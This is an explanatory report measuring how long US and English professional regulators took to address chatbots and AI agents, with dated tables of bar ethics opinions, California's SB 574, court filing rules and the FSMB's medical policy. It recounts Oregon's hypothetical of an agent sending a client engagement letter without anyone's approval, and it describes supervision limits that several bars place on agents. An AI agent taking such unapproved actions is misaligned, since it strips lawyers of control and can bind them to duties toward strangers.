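# How long professional regulators take to respond to new AI capabilities

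## What counts as a release, a response and a lag

A professional regulator is a body that decides who may practise an occupation, sets the rules of practice and punishes those who break them. Lawyers, doctors, accountants, stockbrokers, bankers and insurers all answer to at least one. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and regulators have since had to work out how their rules apply to practitioners who use a language model (a program trained to produce text) to draft a contract, a clinical note or an audit memorandum. Many published their answers months or years after the models came out. The length of the lag depends on which event counts as the release and which document counts as the response, and different choices can change the lag for a single document by most of a year.

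Scholars of technology law call regulation's lag behind technology the pacing problem. In an essay for The Bridge (2018), Adam Thierer describes it as innovation outrunning the ability of laws and regulations to keep up. He blames ever cheaper computing, a public that soon expects to keep each new product, and an American government that has grown worse at adapting. He also quotes the author Larry Downes, who says that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, uses the term only for an "inordinate and unreasonable" lag. Margan argues that rules normally trail inventions and that part of the delay is useful, because a regulator that waits can see which technologies survive and what risks they carry. Waiting can also make control difficult and expensive, because a technology is easiest to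 control while its effects are still hard to foresee. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it. Almost any gap counts as a pacing problem under Thierer's definition, but applying Margan's to a regulator requires measuring the delay and then judging whether it is reasonable.

### The regulators and the people they govern

In the United States, each state's highest court generally controls admission to the legal profession, adopts the rules of conduct and can suspend or disbar lawyers who break them. State bars, some mandatory for all lawyers and some voluntary, do much of the daily work, including writing ethics opinions. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, drafts Model Rules that states use as a pattern, but the rules are not binding on lawyers until a state adopts them.

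Medicine has a similar structure. State medical boards license physicians and can restrict or revoke a licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the American Medical Association publish policies and ethical advice but don't license anyone. State boards of accountancy license certified public accountants (CPAs). A national body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the firms that audit public companies and can fine them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its standards.

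Finance has more layers of regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that writes rules for brokerage firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. Securities commissions such as the SEC oversee investment advisers, exchanges and companies that sell shares to the public. Bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examine banks' internal operations and can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. In each American state, a commissioner or similar official regulates insurers. The commissioners draft model texts together, which take effect only in states that adopt them.

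Nearly all of these bodies have power over the licensed user of a model and little or none over its developer. A state supreme court can disbar a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases, but it cannot discipline OpenAI. The Food and Drug Administration and federal bank agencies are partial exceptions. The FDA deals directly with the makers of software that counts as a medical device, and the bank agencies can examine some of the outside firms that perform services for banks. The other regulators can respond to a new model only by instructing the people who might use it. Dozens of regulators also face the same release on the same day, so their delays can be compared more easily than delays after most other events in regulation.

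### Kinds of response, from weakest to strongest

The weakest response is a public statement, such as a speech, a press release, a consumer warning or the announcement of a task force. Practitioners usually learn little from it beyond the fact that the regulator has noticed the technology.

Advisory guidance is an official text that explains how existing duties apply without creating new ones. It includes bar ethics opinions and many of FINRA's notices to member firms. A lawyer who disregards an ethics opinion commits no offence, but a disciplinary panel may well interpret the underlying duty as the opinion's drafters did.

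A binding rule is a rule, court order or statute whose breach is itself punishable. Discipline ranks above a binding rule and occurs when the regulator applies a rule to a named person or firm and imposes a fine, a suspension or the loss of a licence.

This ladder roughly follows the distinction between soft law, which is voluntary and works through reputation, and hard law, which a government or court can enforce. A document's title is a poor guide to its rung. Margan lists guidelines and principles among the forms of hard law, but many documents called "guidelines" carry no penalty. A safer test is whether anyone can be punished for breaking the document itself, rather than an older duty it interprets.

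Binding rules take longer partly because of procedure. Under notice and comment, the usual American method, an agency drafts a rule, which may take months or years, then publishes it, collects objections, revises it and issues the final rule. Margan describes two variants. Under direct final rulemaking, an uncontroversial rule takes effect if nobody objects within a set number of days. Under negotiated rulemaking, the agency first invites the affected parties to agree on a draft, but must still go through notice and comment. A judge who wants to control how lawyers use AI in a single courtroom can issue a standing order in an afternoon, without any of these steps.

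Stronger responses can come before weaker ones. Many professional rules are technology-neutral, meaning they set a duty or an outcome that applies whatever tool the practitioner uses, so they cover a new model from the day of its release. In June 2023, before most bars had published any advice on chatbots, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge relied on a procedural rule decades older than ChatGPT.

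### Three dates and three lags

Measurement needs three dates. T0 is the start date, usually the public release of a named model or product. T1 is the date of the first official document that addresses the capability, and T2 is the date of the first binding rule. The lags follow by subtraction:

- recognition lag = T1 − T0
- response lag = T2 − T1
- total lag = T2 − T0, which is the sum of the other two

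If a regulator's first document is a binding rule, T1 and T2 coincide and the response lag is zero. If no binding rule exists yet, T2 is missing and the total lag is known only to exceed the time elapsed so far, which statisticians call right-censoring. T2 can be either the date the regulator adopts a rule or the date the rule begins to apply, which is often later and can be a year or more later. Lags measured to the adoption date are not comparable with those measured to the date the rule begins to apply.

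A lag can be negative. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so by a simple count the EU's recognition lag for chat models is about minus 19 months. The proposal required that people be told when they were dealing with a machine, but it had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one only after ChatGPT had become popular. Whether the lag counts as negative therefore depends on how we define "addressing" a capability.

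A document counts as recognition for T1 only if it names the capability or describes it closely enough that a practitioner would recognise it. The ABA's model rule on competence, adopted in 1983, plainly covers a lawyer who relies on a chatbot without checking its output, so a looser definition would date the legal profession's recognition of ChatGPT to 39 years before its release. Under this convention, a regulator whose old rules already work well will appear slow if it sees no need to write new ones.

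### The start dates

The two capability classes that matter most for the professions are chat models, which produce text on request, and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for instance by operating a web browser. The table also includes a model that is important because it can find and exploit software flaws.

| Model or product | Start date | Who could use it then |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | The public, free of charge |
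| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers; developers from a waiting list |
| Claude computer use | 22 October 2024 | Developers, in public beta |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected organisations only |

The first two rows are the best supported. OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free research preview to gather feedback, and Willison (2025), writing on its third anniversary, reports a million sign-ups within five days. GPT-4 reached fewer people at first. In its release notes for 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced the model to Plus subscribers and added that free accounts would see no change.

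Agents have no such clear starting date. In March 2023 OpenAI gave some ChatGPT users plugins, which let the model browse the web or use other companies' services. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) marks the point when outside developers could have a leading model look at a screen, move a cursor, click and type. The model did this poorly. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, it scored 14.9% when it worked from screenshots alone, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. It scored 22.0% when allowed more steps. Anthropic called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

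Operator was an agent for ordinary subscribers, with its own browser. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company trained it to decline banking transactions, to hand control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and to work on email and financial sites only under close supervision. A securities regulator could fairly object that Operator raised few of the questions about agents that the regulator would later have to answer. ChatGPT agent came closer to professional work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a briefing on upcoming client meetings and a slide deck on three competitors as sample requests. Its release date depends on the customer, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes put access for Enterprise customers at 8 August, 22 days after the launch for individuals and small teams. The releases of computer use and ChatGPT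 agent were 268 days apart, so the choice of T0 alone makes any lag measured for agents uncertain by that much.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but gave access only to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and the company said it had no plans to make the model generally available. By then the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A bar association might reasonably wait for a version that lawyers can use, but a bank supervisor cannot, because whoever next obtains similar abilities could threaten banks whether or not the banks have the model themselves. JPMorganChase was one of the launch partners, and many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. The announcement is the earliest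 date on which every regulator could have known about the model, so it is the most defensible T0.

### Rival start dates

The lag could also start on the day a model passes the profession's entrance exam, on the theory that a regulator has little to worry about until then. By this standard, the lag for lawyers starts with GPT-4. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for the exams, though a minority of the questions had appeared in its general training data.

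The dates would differ for other professions. In February 2023, Tiffany Kung and colleagues reported that the original ChatGPT performed at or near the passing threshold on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Later that year, Marc Eulerich and colleagues found that the GPT-3.5 version failed the CPA accountancy exam, while GPT-4 passed once they gave it worked examples and tools such as a calculator. In October 2023, Ethan Callanan and colleagues used mock Chartered Financial Analyst papers and judged that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, had a decent chance of passing the first two of the three levels. These are publication dates, and they depend on when somebody thought to run the test and how much help the researchers allowed.

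A deeper objection to exams is that the problems regulators dealt with first, false citations and leaked client secrets, do not require a competent model. A chatbot that would fail the bar exam can still make up a precedent, and probably does so more often than one that would pass. OpenAI described even GPT-4 as prone to inventing facts and less capable than people in many real-world scenarios.

Wide use within the profession is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it has no definite date. Dating it requires a threshold, say a quarter of practitioners, and surveys frequent enough to show when the profession crossed it. Product changes can serve as a rough substitute. OpenAI's release notes list a setting that let users keep conversations out of training under 3 May 2023, and ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies with stronger security and privacy, under 28 August 2023. For a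 lawyer with a duty of confidentiality, either may have mattered more than a gain in exam scores. Another problem with measuring the lag from wide use is that guidance can influence use. If cautious firms wait for their regulator's guidance before adopting a tool, a slow regulator delays wide use, which makes its response look faster than it was.

Counting the lag from the first public harm ties it to a demonstrated need, but that date depends on when the harm is detected. Opposing counsel and judges check citations in open court, whereas an error in a clinical note may stay in a confidential file for years. A regulator that acted before anything went wrong would have either no start date or a negative lag that depended on when a harm elsewhere became public.

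Release dates avoid most of these difficulties. They are public and exact to the day, and they do not depend on the regulator's conduct or a researcher's choice of threshold. But a lag measured from release includes months when hardly anyone in the profession was using the product, so release dates tend to give the longest lags.

### A worked example

On 29 July 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, its first formal ethics opinion on lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion came 607 days after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 503 days after the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

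The other start dates give shorter lags. The lag is 403 days if counted from the New York judge's order of 22 June 2023, taken as the first widely known harm, and 336 days if counted from the launch of ChatGPT Enterprise. The longest of the counts for this document is nearly double the shortest.

The opinion came 85 days before Anthropic released computer use the following October. Its recognition lag for agents is therefore minus 85 days if guidance on generative AI tools in general also covers software that acts on a lawyer's behalf. Under the stricter convention, the opinion counts as a response only to chat models, and the lag for agents continues after it.

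All of these figures are recognition lags for the ABA only. The state bars of California and Florida, for example, had published their own guidance months earlier. The ABA cannot supply a T2 because it has no power to bind lawyers. That date has to come from a state's highest court, a judge's order or a legislature, and it can differ between states or courtrooms.

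## The dated record for lawyers

American regulators of lawyers responded to ChatGPT one jurisdiction at a time, over more than two and a half years, and up to half of them may not have responded yet. The State Bar of California was the first to advise practising lawyers, on 16 November 2023, 351 days after ChatGPT's release. By the time the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024, eleven jurisdictions had published something.

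Most of the dates come from two lists. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, revised its tracker *AI Legal Regulation by State* on 12 October 2026 and tabulated only documents its staff had read. NetForLawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) adds Mississippi and gives the month for two opinions that carry no date. The table below shows, for each jurisdiction, the earliest document in either list that tells practising lawyers how to use generative AI. A range of days means only the month or year is available.

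| Jurisdiction | Document | Date | Days since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Practical Guidance | 16 November 2023 | 351 |
| Florida | Opinion 24-1 | 19 January 2024 | 415 |
| Louisiana | Supreme Court letter to the bar | 22 January 2024 | 418 |
| New Jersey | Preliminary guidelines | 24 January 2024 | 420 |
| New Hampshire | Ethics committee article | 8 February 2024 | 435 |
| Kentucky | Opinion E-457 | 15 March 2024 | 471 |
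| New York | State bar task force report | 6 April 2024 | 493 |
| District of Columbia | Opinion 388 | April 2024 | 488–517 |
| Missouri | Informal Opinion 2024-11 | 25 April 2024 | 512 |
| Pennsylvania | Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200 | 22 May 2024 | 539 |
| West Virginia | Opinion 24-01 | June 2024 | 549–578 |
| *ABA (national)* | Formal Opinion 512 | 29 July 2024 | 607 |
| Minnesota | Regulator's column | September 2024 | 641–670 |
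| New Mexico | Opinion 2024-004 | 24 September 2024 | 664 |
| North Carolina | 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1 | 1 November 2024 | 702 |
| Mississippi | Opinion 267 | November 2024 | 702–731 |
| Illinois | Supreme Court policy | 18 December 2024 | 749 |
| Texas | Opinion 705 | February 2025 | 794–821 |
| Oregon | Formal Opinion 2025-205 | February 2025 | 794–821 |
| Alaska | Opinion 2025-1 | 23 April 2025 | 875 |
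| Washington | Advisory Opinion 2025-05 | 2025 | 763–1,127 |
| Virginia | Opinion 1901 (fees only) | 24 November 2025 | 1,090 |
| Colorado | Amended conduct rules | 8 January 2026 | 1,135 |
| Ohio | Staff ethics guide | April 2026 | 1,218–1,247 |
| Alabama | Formal Opinion 2026-01 | May 2026 | 1,248–1,278 |
| Rhode Island | Interim guidelines | June 2026 | 1,279–1,308 |
| Georgia | Toolkit | Last updated 9 July 2026 | 1,317 at most |

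Some of these dates are imprecise or depend on which step is counted. Alaska's ethics committee approved its opinion on 3 April 2025, and the bar's governors approved it 20 days later. The Alabama date is the month in which the bar uploaded the file. The New Hampshire date is the day its ethics committee sent an article for review before publication. If the table included guidance for judges, Michigan would be first, because the State Bar of Michigan issued an opinion on judges' competence with AI on 27 October 2023, 331 days after ChatGPT's release.

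### How many jurisdictions have no opinion

The table covers 26 of 51 jurisdictions (the fifty states and the District of Columbia). The other 25 had no confirmed document of this kind in October 2026. Fifteen jurisdictions have a numbered ethics opinion from a statewide body. California and New York, which have two of the country's largest bars, are not among them. California published "practical guidance" instead, and New York's formal opinions on AI come from the New York City Bar Association.

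The figure of 25 is probably too high. Vaquill warns that a state missing from its tables may have guidance it did not confirm. The State Bar of Michigan, for example, has published answers to lawyers' common questions about AI that neither list includes. Several of the 25 have also acted through their courts. Connecticut and one of Oklahoma's two highest courts have binding rules on AI in court filings, and Delaware, Massachusetts and South Carolina have policies that cover judges and court staff.

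If the count is complete, the median jurisdiction, the 26th of 51 to respond, took about 1,300 days, or three and a half years. Any document the lists missed would lower that figure. Every state's older conduct rules still apply, so "regulatory vacuum", the phrase used in an ABA Journal column, is too strong.

### What prompted the guidance

Drafters often mention the event or development that led them to write. The table codes nine documents by the occasion their drafters gave.

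| Document | Occasion given | Code |
|---|---|---|
| California guidance, 2023 | A fast-changing technology with novel issues | Technology |
| Florida 24-1 | The release of ChatGPT | Release |
| New Jersey guidelines | Invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca* | Harm |
| D.C. Opinion 388 | The unchecked citations in *Mata* | Harm |
| Oregon 2026-208 | Growing use of chatbots, with little ethical analysis | Use |
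| Alabama 2026-01 | AI's move from novelty to daily work | Use |
| California guidance, 2026 | A direction from the state Supreme Court | Instruction |
| California rule proposals, 2026 | The same direction, and continuing false citations | Instruction and harm |
| California SB 574, 2026 | A steady stream of cases of careless reliance | Harm |

The New York case *Mata v. Avianca* ended in the $5,000 fine in June 2023. New Jersey's guidelines came 216 days after the judge's order, and Florida's opinion came 211 days after it. Florida's drafters therefore knew of the harm as well as the release, so their mention of the release is weak evidence of what prompted them to act. The 2026 documents instead cite everyday use and accumulated errors, which makes sense three years later, but nine documents are too few to establish a trend.

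None of the seven bodies behind these documents said it acted because of another jurisdiction's guidance, although copying was common. In the 2023 memorandum *California State Bar recommendation use of generative AI*, the State Bar of California's ethics committee called the existing rules "robust" and judged that they covered the "landscape of issues" raised by generative AI "in its current forms". Two months later, the Louisiana Supreme Court's general counsel used the same three phrases in a letter to that state's bar. The New York City Bar followed the format of California's guidance in August 2024, and a Minnesota regulator's column the next month summarised the ABA's opinion. Borrowing a finished text leaves a committee much less to write, and it also means that the documents in the table are not 26 independent responses.

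### Old duties applied to a new tool

The opinions differ little in substance. Nearly all of them take the duties that lawyers already owe and work out what each requires of someone using a chatbot:

- Competence requires a lawyer to understand what the tool can do and how it fails.
- Confidentiality limits what client information a lawyer may type into it, depending on how the vendor stores and reuses the text.
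- Supervision makes the lawyer answerable for the output, much as for a paralegal's work. Alabama, Florida and Texas all compare the tool to a nonlawyer assistant.
- Candour to the court means checking that every cited case exists and supports the point.
- The rule on reasonable fees bars charging for hours that nobody worked. In North Carolina's example, a lawyer who finishes a three-hour job in one hour with AI may bill for one.

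Many of the opinions also include a duty to tell clients about the use of AI when it matters to them. These duties were already law, so an ethics committee could explain them without action by a court or legislature. The Louisiana letter contained only a reminder of these duties and a promise to keep watch.

The bars' disagreements concern client consent and fees. West Virginia advises lawyers to consult clients and get their written consent before using AI. New Jersey's guidelines do not require lawyers to disclose AI use, and Oregon requires informed consent before lawyers enter client information into an open model, meaning one that may share or reuse what users enter. Kentucky tells lawyers to consider charging less when AI saves them time, while Virginia lets them keep a reasonable flat fee even if AI sped up the work.

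Relying on existing duties let the bars act without new law, but it doesn't explain why so many took years. The duties were the same in November 2022 as in May 2026, when the Alabama State Bar uploaded an opinion that rests on them. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) denies, "contrary to popular perception", that AI creates any new ethical duties, which is close to what California's committee had concluded two and a half years earlier. The gap between California and Alabama probably reflects when each committee took up the question and how long its approvals took, rather than the question's legal difficulty.

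### Guidance on agents

By 2026 some bars had begun to address AI agents explicitly. The next table shows response times measured from two of the possible start dates for agents, the releases of computer use and ChatGPT agent.

| Document | Date | Days since computer use | Days since ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 2025-05 | 2025 | 71–435 | −197 to 167 |
| California Supreme Court letter | 22 August 2025 | 304 | 36 |
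| Oregon 2026-208 | February 2026 | 467–494 | 199–226 |
| California revised guidance | 14 May 2026 | 569 | 301 |
| Alabama 2026-01 | May 2026 | 556–586 | 288–318 |
| New York State Bar guidelines | 31 October 2026 | 739 | 471 |

Washington's opinion seems to be the earliest addressed to lawyers. It applies seven duties to "AI-enabled tools" and defines the term to include agents. The California letter is earlier than Oregon's opinion and names agentic AI, so it counts as recognition under the usual convention. But the court addressed the letter to the State Bar, and California lawyers did not receive advice until 265 days later.

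The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) covers a narrow use of AI, chatbots on law firm websites that greet possible clients and collect their details. The bar lets lawyers use these chatbots, with or without an AI agent behind them, subject to conditions. Lawyers must understand how the product stores information. They should also investigate the vendor and any third-party software in the product, and be able to monitor and change the chatbot's replies. The chatbot must not mislead people about the lawyer's experience or results, or try to give legal advice. The bar also recommends clear disclaimers and an automatic alert to a responsible lawyer, and asks lawyers to promptly enter prospective clients into the system that checks for conflicts of interest.

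The Oregon bar gives a good example of what can go wrong with an agent. A lawyer gives the agent the goal of engaging a person as a client, and the agent divides the goal into tasks: gathering information, drafting an engagement letter and updating the firm's records. It may then send the letter without asking anyone. In Oregon a lawyer-client relationship depends on what the client reasonably believes, so the lawyer may owe duties to a stranger. The bar only calls it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval before a chatbot takes autonomous action.

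State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced the 2023 text, covers far more of legal practice. It recognises that agents can revise pleadings over several rounds, prepare responses to an opponent's requests for evidence, coordinate document review and handle client intake. Without meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer, however, an agent may not:

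- make substantive legal determinations
- communicate legal advice
- prepare and file pleadings
- act for a client in any other representative capacity

The bar says lawyers must not let an AI system file documents autonomously, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf. An agent may not send client information outside the firm on its own without appropriate safeguards and human review. Since an agent may have standing access to a firm's email, calendars and client files, the lawyer must also limit that access. In general, a lawyer must provide more oversight as the system gains autonomy.

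Oregon and California both expect lawyers to supervise AI, but they base this on different duties. The Oregon State Bar relies on Rule 5.3, which governs lawyers' responsibility for nonlawyer assistants. The State Bar of California states in a footnote that the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents". California's basis seems stronger because it doesn't depend on treating a program as a member of staff. California's guidance also defines generative AI to include "any current or future computational system" that produces outputs, recommendations or actions. If that definition holds, the guidance already covers capabilities that don't exist yet, although a lawyer faced with one would find only general principles.

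Alabama's opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to both generative and agentic AI. The bar allows lawyers to use both, and recommends written policies on AI use and human review of the work for solo practitioners as well as large firms. The National Law Review commentary *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) describes the opinion as an explanation of longstanding duties.

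The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 31 October 2026, along with a proposal to update the guidelines periodically. The document includes a separate guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". According to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*, the association also told lawyers not to charge clients for the time AI saved or the time spent learning a new tool. The association is voluntary, and its guidelines do not bind New York's lawyers.

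### California's path to a binding rule

California has the best-documented attempt to turn advice into rules. According to a memorandum posted by the Arizona Courts, the 2023 guidance is weaker than a formal ethics opinion or a rule amendment, but it can be cited against a lawyer in a disciplinary case. The bar's committee had left open the possibility of new rules.

On 22 August 2025, 645 days after the guidance, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its principles into the comments to the Rules of Professional Conduct, the explanatory notes printed beneath each rule. The court said it wanted to make sure that lawyers across the state knew of the guidance. It also directed the bar to consider adding guidance on recent or upcoming developments, including agents.

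Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, set out what the bar did next. Its ethics committee reconvened a working group with outside experts, who watched live demonstrations of agents. On 13 March 2026, 203 days after the letter, the committee approved draft comments to six rules for public consultation:

- competence (1.1)
- communication with clients (1.4)
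- confidentiality (1.6)
- candour to courts (3.3)
- managing lawyers' responsibilities (5.1)
- supervision of nonlawyers (5.3)

Six days later it emailed every licensed lawyer in the state about false citations and about the consultation, which closed on 4 May. The bar's trustees approved the revised guidance at their meeting that month, so lawyers had new advice on agents while the amendments were still in draft.

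The committee then rewrote three of the six proposals. Under the new comment on confidentiality in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), typing information into an AI tool would count as revealing it only if this creates a "substantial risk" of improper use. The new comment on competence would require lawyers to use professional judgement about both what they enter and what the tool produces. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) describes the first change as raising the threshold for violations and the second as broadening the duty. The committee approved the new drafts on 12 June and took comments until 6 August.

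The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed the AI amendments for a third round of comment in early December 2026. The deadline was 12 January 2027, 508 days after the court's letter. The amendments must then go to the trustees and to the Supreme Court for adoption.

These amendments would be weaker than the headline of LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) suggests. The bar proposes to change only comments, and under California's rule 1.0 a comment is no basis for discipline. Adoption would therefore not supply T2, because nobody could be punished for breaching the comments themselves. In the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, a legal-services vendor complained that the first draft never used the term "agentic AI", although the court had asked about it. The draft's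 references to "technology, including artificial intelligence" would cover agents anyway, and the bar put its specific advice about them in the guidance. But the court had wanted the material in the comments because lawyers were more likely to see it there, so the vendor has a point.

The legislature acted first, with Senate Bill 574 by Senator Umberg. The bill passed the state Senate 39–0, and the governor approved it on 30 September 2026. In *SB 574* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified the bill by citing the steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges had relied carelessly on faulty AI output. The act forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and restricts entering confidential and other nonpublic information into AI systems. It also requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify output and correct errors,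 and to tell the court when they have used generative AI on a document they submit. *Use AI?* (2026), from the California Courts Newsroom, had highlighted the disclosure duty before the governor signed the bill.

One provision, which reaches beyond AI, bars court papers from containing any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified. The law firm Holland & Knight reads this as covering every citation, including one supplied by a paralegal or copied from an old brief, according to Carolino (2026) in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*.

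Legislators softened parts of the bill as they revised it. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that an early draft would have made judges disclose any reliance on generative AI in their rulings, but later drafts dropped this requirement. Legislators also changed the requirement that lawyers have "read and verified" each citation, so that they only had to have verified it.

California's T2 for chat models comes from SB 574, if the orders of individual judges are excluded. The total lag to the governor's approval is 1,400 days, with a recognition lag of 351 days and a response lag of 1,049. The total is 1,493 days if measured to 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. It is less clear whether the act also provides a T2 for agents. Its ban on delegating legal practice to generative AI would seem to cover an agent that advises clients unsupervised, but the official summary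 does not mention agents.

### Rule changes in other states

Colorado's Supreme Court amended its lawyer conduct rules on 8 January 2026, before California acted, and the changes took effect immediately. The court was taking public comment in November 2025, according to the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *OARC Update November 2025*. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* describes a drafting subcommittee that went through every rule, studied the available tools and wanted to avoid "serial amendments" as technology changed.

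The Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) adds a paragraph to the introduction to the rules, revises a comment on competence and adds a comment listing other duties that AI can affect. The new paragraph warns that a lawyer who uses AI may face discipline for any resulting violation, but the rule violated would be an older one. As in the ABA's model, Colorado's comments guide interpretation and only the text of a rule is authoritative. The amendments carry more authority than an ethics opinion because a supreme court issued them, but they create no new offence, so 8 January 2026 is better treated as a date of recognition than as T2. The matter was still open in July 2026, when the agenda of the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) committee on conduct rules included reports on a state bar task force's AI recommendations and on other states' AI amendments.

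Other courts wrote duties that they can enforce directly, though only on people who file documents:

- The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals adopted a rule on 18 February 2026, 1,176 days after ChatGPT. Someone responsible for a filing must verify any part that generative AI produced or changed, and the court can strike the document or hold the filer in contempt.
- Florida's Supreme Court amended its filing rule on 28 May 2026, with effect from 15 June. Anyone who signs a filing now vouches that the authorities in it exist and are accurately cited. The response lag, counted from the Florida Bar's opinion, is 860 days.
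- Connecticut's rule took effect on 23 June 2026, 1,301 days after ChatGPT. A person who files a document made with generative AI must independently verify its citations and evidence, or risk losing the case by default.

Florida's rule does not require lawyers to disclose AI use, and a companion order bars the state's courts from adding their own disclosure requirements. California chose the opposite policy four months later. Rhode Island's Supreme Court paired advisory guidelines with a new comment on technological competence.

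The ABA may also amend its Model Rules. A New York City Bar committee has called for a national framework on AI within those rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Even if the ABA agreed, each state would still have to adopt the change.

### England and Wales

In England and Wales, the first document came from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors and most law firms. It published a report on the risks and uses of AI in the legal market on 20 November 2023, 355 days after ChatGPT's release and four days after California's guidance. The Bar Council, which represents barristers but leaves regulation to the Bar Standards Board, issued guidance on ChatGPT and similar tools on 30 January 2024, 426 days after the release. Both bodies relied on existing duties. In June 2025 the High Court, in two cases involving false citations,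 warned that guidance alone was not enough to stop the misuse of AI and called on the profession's leaders and regulators to ensure lawyers followed the guidance.

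## The dated record for doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the national body for the boards that license American doctors, published its AI policy on 2 May 2024, 519 days after ChatGPT's release. One day earlier, a Utah statute had taken effect that required doctors and other licensed professionals to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI. California's lawyers got advice first and a statute almost three years later. Legislatures moved sooner in medicine, largely because medical boards have no power over much of what worries people about medical AI.

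### Three authorities and the gap between them

Medical boards share authority over medical AI with legislatures and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices, including some software, before they go on sale. Legislatures define the practice of medicine and give the boards their powers. They can also regulate clinics, insurers and software companies that are outside the boards' authority.

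A chatbot can be outside the scope of all three. A doctor might type a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose model and ask for likely diagnoses. Software counts as a device only if its maker intends a medical use, and a company selling a general assistant can say that it intends none. Even software built for doctors may be exempt. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) reports that some clinical tools fall outside the FDA's scope and that no national policy covers AI that isn't a device.

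The medical board has authority over the doctor in this example, but usually looks at the case only after a complaint. Unless a legislature requires it, nobody has to check whether the chatbot gives good medical advice before the doctor relies on it. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine.

### The FSMB's 2024 policy

The FSMB began work on AI before ChatGPT was released. It held a symposium with a law firm in November 2019 and then set up a taskforce, which concluded that AI was a tool and that the first guidance should cover the duties of doctors who use it. Still, ChatGPT seems to have made the subject familiar. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the Journal of Medical Regulation, many healthcare regulators know AI through ChatGPT.

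The FSMB's delegates adopted the policy in April 2024, and the FSMB published it on 2 May. The full text, FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), applies existing duties to a new tool, as the bar opinions do. It makes the doctor ultimately responsible for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. More specifically, doctors should:

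- understand a tool's design, training data and outputs well enough to judge its reliability and spot bias
- record a reason for following the tool's recommendation, and also for departing from it
- check any medical record that AI has drafted
- get the patient's consent before applying a tool to their care, and explain how they used it

Under the duty to give reasons, a doctor who simply follows the AI may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. For "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, the FSMB still expects doctors to give a "reasonable interpretation" of how the tool reached its output. Few doctors could do this for a large language model except by working out the answer themselves, so in practice they must check the recommendation independently.

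In the policy, the FSMB asks boards to write clear guidelines on telling patients about AI, to keep their power to discipline doctors who misuse it, and to review how their state defines the practice of medicine. It also warns them against regulating things outside their purview. It recommends more scrutiny as a tool's functions come closer to practising medicine, but advises against rules for specific applications because the regulatory process "will not be able to keep pace" with the technology, so the lack of binding board rules is partly a choice.

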